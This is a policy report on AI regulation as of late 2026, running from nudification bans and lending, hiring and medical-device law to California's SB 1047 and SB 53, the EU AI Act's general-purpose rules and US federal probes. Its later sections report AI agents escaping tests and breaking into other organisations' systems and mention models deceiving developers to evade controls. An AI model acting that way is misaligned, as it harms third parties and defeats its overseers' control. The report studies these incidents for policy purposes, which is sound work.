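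A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material, or if its general image generator foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using AI to make such material. The ban therefore gives the makers of general tools a reason to build in filters and respond to reports of misuse, even though it targets one use.

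*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU on the first day of the ban. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. A site can legally stay online if it reliably obtains consent from the people in its images, but *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nobody can verify the sites' safeguards.

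A week before the ban began, three member states still lacked the legal basis to enforce it, according to the Green party's press release *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026). Austria had still not named an authority, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but a fine does little to deter an anonymous operator abroad.

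Laws may be easier to enforce against other companies. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these apps. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and the firms that register domain names. A payment company can stop serving a site without finding out who runs it or which model it uses.

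A few days of results can't show whether the ban works, but Shultz and colleagues have provided a baseline. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, linked 46 women and four men to sexual deepfakes, and found manipulated images of eight of the women online. Repeating the search in a year would show whether fewer people are affected, which matters more than how many sites the authorities have closed.

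### Older laws applied to AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI by mid-2025. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The maker had tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics, where it detected 87% of cases and cleared 91% of patients without the disease. The FDA authorises most AI devices through an easier route, in which the manufacturer shows, often without a new clinical trial, that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

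Researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls show that device law can get faulty products corrected, but their timing suggests that the checks before sale missed some faults. Neither figure measures how many patients the law protected. Hospitals might find this out by testing two sepsis tools on the same patients' records. Epic sold its tool without FDA authorisation, while the FDA reviewed the other, Sepsis ImmunoScore, before allowing its sale in 2024.

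Since the 1970s, American lenders that refuse a credit application have had to tell the applicant the main reasons, usually within 30 days. The federal consumer finance regulator confirmed in 2022 that this applies even if the lender's algorithm is too complex to explain easily. Because a refusal triggers this duty, a lender can't avoid it by arguing that software counted for only a third of the decision, as an employer can in New York City.

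In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that its AI lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that it gave inaccurate reasons for refusals. Notice of the reasons for a refusal can help an applicant correct a false record, but it is hard to measure whether such notices reduce discrimination, partly because American lenders generally can't ask applicants about their race unless they are applying for a mortgage.

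Older employment law has also produced results. In 2023 the federal employment regulator obtained $365,000 for more than 200 applicants from a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older people. A federal judge has allowed rejected applicants to sue Workday, a vendor of hiring software, for age discrimination on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Older law may therefore reach vendors that Local Law 144 does not cover. The tutoring case compensated identifiable victims, and no one has shown that Local Law 144 has done the same. But the discrimination in that case was unusually blatant, and it is much harder to detect when software only ranks older applicants a little lower.

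### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Britain has gone furthest in relying on regulators that already exist. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the government told these regulators to supervise AI where people use it and to prefer guidance to new rules. As early as 2021, the government accepted that this approach could lead to contradictory rules in different sectors and overlapping duties. Four regulators, including those for data protection and finance, had already set up a forum to coordinate their work.

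According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), the Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write rules specifically for AI because the technology changes within months. It relies instead on general duties, such as treating customers well and making senior managers answerable for what goes wrong. About three quarters of financial firms were using AI by November 2024, and they have to work out for themselves how these duties apply.

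Shelby identifies a failure that some of those rules could fail to cover. A lender's model may become less accurate as the lender takes on a new kind of customer. The model would still process every application on time, so it wouldn't break a rule that limits how long a service may be unavailable. To catch the problem, the lender would have to monitor the model's decisions and set in advance the level of error at which it would stop using the model.

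Many banks also depend on the same few AI suppliers, and no single bank can tell how much its competitors depend on them too. A 2023 law lets the Treasury bring critical suppliers under the financial regulators' supervision. Regulators that oversee the use of AI can therefore end up supervising the companies that supply it.

It is hard to say whether Britain's approach has reduced harm, because nobody has comparable figures for how many bank customers AI harmed before and after the regulators acted. A parliamentary committee warned in January 2026 that the financial authorities' wait-and-see approach could expose consumers to serious harm.

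### Texas and the harmless uses

New York City's narrow definition let employers escape the law. A definition can also be so broad that it covers activity that doesn't need regulation, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue about HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until mid-March 2025. Proposals in at least a dozen states used the same basic framework as HB 1709.

HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that it could include each small choice leading to the final one. An employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a chatbot. Ball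 and Ramakrishnan say the bill would have covered millions of such harmless uses.

Suppose a company uses AI in 300 ways related to hiring, and a law requires a ten-hour assessment of each. The assessments would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. If the law covered only the five systems that score or reject applicants, the assessments would take 50 hours.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect costs like these to deter some companies from using AI and to make others leave every decision about it to senior managers. They cite Ding's argument that general-purpose technologies bring the greatest benefits when many people can experiment with them. Deployers would also have had to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find difficult.

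The objection depends on how courts would have read HB 1709. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that judges might have rejected the broadest reading as absurd, but a company would have had to act without knowing whether they would. The bill never became law, so its effect on adoption is a prediction. The employer that gave up hiring software for its New York City jobs is a small piece of evidence for that prediction.

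Texas passed a much narrower law, HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. It dropped the assessments for private companies and instead bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, among other purposes. Only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Unequal results alone don't prove intent. The law therefore puts little burden on honest companies, but it will rarely reach hiring software that is biased by accident.

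### Rules that accumulate

Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, objects that rules for particular uses accumulate on general systems. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which can subject the same system to general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements. A fraud regulator considers only fraud and a trade union only jobs, so each may ask for a reasonable restriction, but nobody weighs all the restrictions against the system's benefits. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor can also help a criminal, so a rule against the criminal use may make the model a worse tutor.

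Leicht also predicts a political backlash that removes useful protections along with burdensome ones. Colorado's repeal of its impact assessments fits that prediction, although the state repealed a single law, not an accumulation of sector rules. Leicht would instead regulate developers and inputs such as computing power, and accepts that some preventable scams and job losses would then occur. This is a serious drawback for people whom a biased system rejects, since few rules on developers would help them.

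### Narrower rules and exemptions

Lawmakers can answer part of both objections by defining more carefully when a law applies. The AI Act exempts systems on its high-risk list that do only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, if they pose no significant risk. The provider must still record why it thinks the exemption applies, and an authority can ask to see the record. New York City's law has no such requirement, so employers can decide in private that it doesn't cover them. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act clarified that AI used for convenience or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component just because it is in a regulated product. Where product law already gives equivalent protection, the Commission can remove duplicate duties.

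Exempting small companies reduces costs but leaves people unprotected. HB 1709 exempted businesses that the federal Small Business Administration classed as small, which weakens Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a small business advertising a job. Small businesses make up more than 99% of American firms and employ nearly half of private-sector workers. Exempting them would therefore spare almost every firm the paperwork, while the law would still cover the employers of around half of those workers. The EU instead lets smaller providers meet some duties in a simpler way.

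Laws on the use of AI also add less of a burden than a list of their duties suggests, because some of those duties overlap with existing law. A bank already has to explain why it refused a loan, and an employer can be sued for discriminatory hiring, whether or not either uses AI. An assessment that helps a company meet those older duties isn't entirely a new cost. But where an older law already covers the decision, legislators should first check whether its regulator has the staff and technical skill to enforce it. Enforcing New York City's law would have required both even if its definition had been perfect.

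## What laws on frontier developers have achieved

Laws on frontier developers are about as new as most laws on the use of AI. California's took effect in January 2026, and the European Union could not fine developers of general-purpose models until that August. But the agent breaches of 2026 tested these laws early, because the breaches happened at companies that lawmakers had particularly wanted to cover.

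### SB 1047 and its veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, along with some adapted versions. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. The shutdown duty would have applied only to models the developer still controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have been barred from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* describes as mass casualties or comparably grave harm to public safety.

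The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier laws up to June 2026, reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

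Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Large models would have faced strict standards even for trivial uses. He also warned that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

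The first objection summarizes the case for use-based regulation. It is a good reason not to hold a developer responsible for every hospital that uses its model, but a weaker reason to leave out the dangers that SB 1047 addressed, since someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask for it at home, which is not a high-risk setting. The breaches of 2026 didn't involve a high-risk setting either, so a law that applied only in such settings would not have covered them.

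A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and also applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model. It differs mainly in what it requires developers to do.

### From safeguards to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers would design their own precautions and disclose them, and others would check whether what they disclosed was true.

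SB 53 applies most of its duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, and report critical safety incidents, and it may not punish whistleblowers.

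State legislators cut much of the verification from these bills before they became law. California legislators added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. New York also removed them from its RAISE Act, along with protection for whistleblowers. Illinois kept them in SB 315.

| Law | Who has duties | Outside checks | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Position in December 2026 |
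|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers, computing providers, auditors | Required | 72 hours | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers | Optional | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers | Optional | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers, auditors | Required | 15 days | Approved in 2026 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers, with light duties for companies that adapt models | Required by a voluntary code, with exceptions | 2–15 days, depending on the harm | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

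The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. A developer has to evaluate any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The EU's AI Office, which enforces these duties, can also apply them to a smaller model that poses a comparable risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details and includes risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

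CSIS uses Epoch AI's estimates to show how much the threshold affects the number of models a law covers. In May 2026 Epoch AI tracked three models above California's threshold of 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about 15 more between that and the EU's threshold of 10^25. The EU's threshold therefore covered roughly six times as many of these models as California's. Companies seldom publish how much computation they use, so both counts could be too low.

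The fines differ even more. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum for one violation would be:

California: $1 million, or 0.005% of turnover

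EU: 0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

A company of that size would hardly notice California's fine, though it might care about the publicity or about what came out in court.

### A year after SB 53

An effective disclosure law must get companies to publish their precautions, get them to follow what they published, and make the public safer as a result. There is decent evidence for the first, little for the second, and almost none for the third.

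Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The timing suggests that the laws had some influence. The institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some set no numerical limits, did not provide for a truly independent audit, or left it unclear who had the authority to stop a release.

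It is much harder to establish whether the companies do what they have published. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check. California depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, much as New York City's hiring law depends on complaints. The paper also quotes Newsom's verdict that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

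The most detailed study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) judge the law mainly by whether it produces evidence that later policy can use. They call it a critical first step, but a year after it passed, they treat some basic questions as open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to build up the field of independent testing, ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

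The group knows the law well, but some of its members have a stake in it. One writer has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, now works at OpenAI.

The public can't yet see how many incidents companies have reported, because the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. That summary will be hard to interpret, because the law itself increases the share of incidents that officials hear about.

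The breaches are discouraging evidence on whether the laws have reduced risk. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks, SB 53 was in force, and the EU's duties had applied for almost a year, yet both companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test. There might have been more breaches without the laws, so these cases don't prove that the laws had no effect. To find out, an independent tester would have to run the same containment tests at several developers every year.

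### Whether Europe's law covers a model in testing

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the office also asked developers of the most capable models about their additional duties. The requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, says the office asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

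OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the breaches, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and demanded more. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

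Some lawyers doubt that it has the power to go further. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' breaches happened during testing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In his view, an agent that escapes from a test has not entered service in any ordinary sense.

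The Commission's position isn't entirely consistent. It told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face, which has European customers. Under that reading, a developer could test carelessly for years without breaking an enforceable rule until a model escaped. The 1838 steamboat law had a similar weakness where it relied on an explosion as evidence of negligence.

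OpenAI's case is especially awkward because the model most involved in the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the EU AI Act's main safety duties begin when a company places a model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models a company uses only internally. Before any of the breaches, Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, identified four legal arguments for that conclusion and objections to them. A court may have to decide whether the Act covers such models.

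The available remedies are also designed for products on sale. The AI Office can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, but this achieves nothing if customers never had access to it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin, told Soares that regulators should specify what else they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

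### Which breaches companies had to report

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to do so, but may not require reports of similar incidents in future. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. OpenAI did not report that incident, although according to Soares the Act required it to.

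OpenAI filed a report about agents that took over a German wiki. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. The code of practice sets its deadlines by the type of harm, so it has no obvious deadline for an agent that only does something nobody intended.

California's definition is even narrower. As enacted, SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also requires a report when a model deceives the developer to evade its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody was physically hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that it didn't have to report the incident to California. This wording excludes many near misses, from which engineers learn a great deal.

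Illinois's law may cover developers' internal work better. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the law lists development among the activities that trigger it. The main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, but assessments of internal use and a yearly outside audit indirectly cover earlier stages.

### Ordinary law in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the same companies without any AI statute. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents, as *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny,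 2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Hugging Face was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents broke in, so deception may be easier to prove than unfairness. The FTC would have a case if a company advertised secure testing but didn't practise it, which may be why the agency asked for marketing materials.

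This power has no exemption for research and no compute threshold. But it depends on what a company has told the public, so it is harder to use against a developer that promises little. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

Private lawsuits are another route. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law, which would also apply to a person who broke into the same systems. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. If the suit succeeds, it will support the argument that old laws can deal with some harm that begins at a developer.

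### The White House accord and three bills

The FTC confirmed its investigation one day after technology leaders signed what Ruberry (*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026) calls a self-regulatory accord at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

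The administration has used binding powers selectively. In June it issued only a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government before release. The same month, it used export controls to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals, which *Transformer* compares in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

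- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

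The SAFE AI Act would address the breaches best. An evaluator in the building might have noticed how OpenAI was testing its internal research model, which a requirement for approval before release would not by itself have affected. Liability to third parties would also let Hugging Face bring a claim without showing that OpenAI broke a computer crime law. However, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

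None of the three is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes strong AI legislation much more likely, according to *Transformer*'s "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026). A bill would still need President Trump's signature.

### Writing company practice into law

Critics say these laws mostly require what the leading developers already did, and the record supports them. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and that those that mirrored industry practice passed. It also cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' published frameworks closely matched the EU's code.

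Defenders can answer that a legal duty matters even when it requires only what companies already do. A company under commercial pressure can quietly drop a voluntary commitment, but under SB 53 it risks a penalty if it ignores its own framework. The law also binds developers that never adopted the leading companies' practices. Some duties, such as Illinois's compulsory audits, go beyond common practice. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks for the EU's code, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

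But a law that enforces a company's own promises gives it a reason to promise less. A prosecutor can check whether a company broke a promise that agents will never have internet access during security tests, but has almost nothing to enforce if the company promised only to take appropriate precautions. The Future of Life Institute found frameworks without numerical limits, which is consistent with this incentive, although companies wrote vague frameworks before SB 53 existed. Minimum standards set by a regulator would remove the incentive, but they would also remove the flexibility that made SB 53 acceptable to industry.

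### Harms too small to count

Another complaint is that these laws do nothing for a patient with a false note in their medical record or an applicant rejected by biased software. This is largely true of the American laws, whose definitions of catastrophic risk start at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The EU's code covers risks to fundamental rights, but it places the duty on the developer, who doesn't know which hospital or employer is using the model.

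Supporters reply that frontier laws were always meant to work alongside other laws. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the 30 days before the veto. That reply is fair as long as the other laws exist and somebody enforces them, but Colorado's repeal and New York City's record put both in doubt.

Agents that break into a wiki or a software library do too little damage to fall under SB 53 and don't belong to any regulated use. Legislators could close much of this gap without adding much burden by keeping the $1 billion threshold for the heavier duties and requiring developers to report every unauthorised entry into someone else's computers, whether or not it did any damage.
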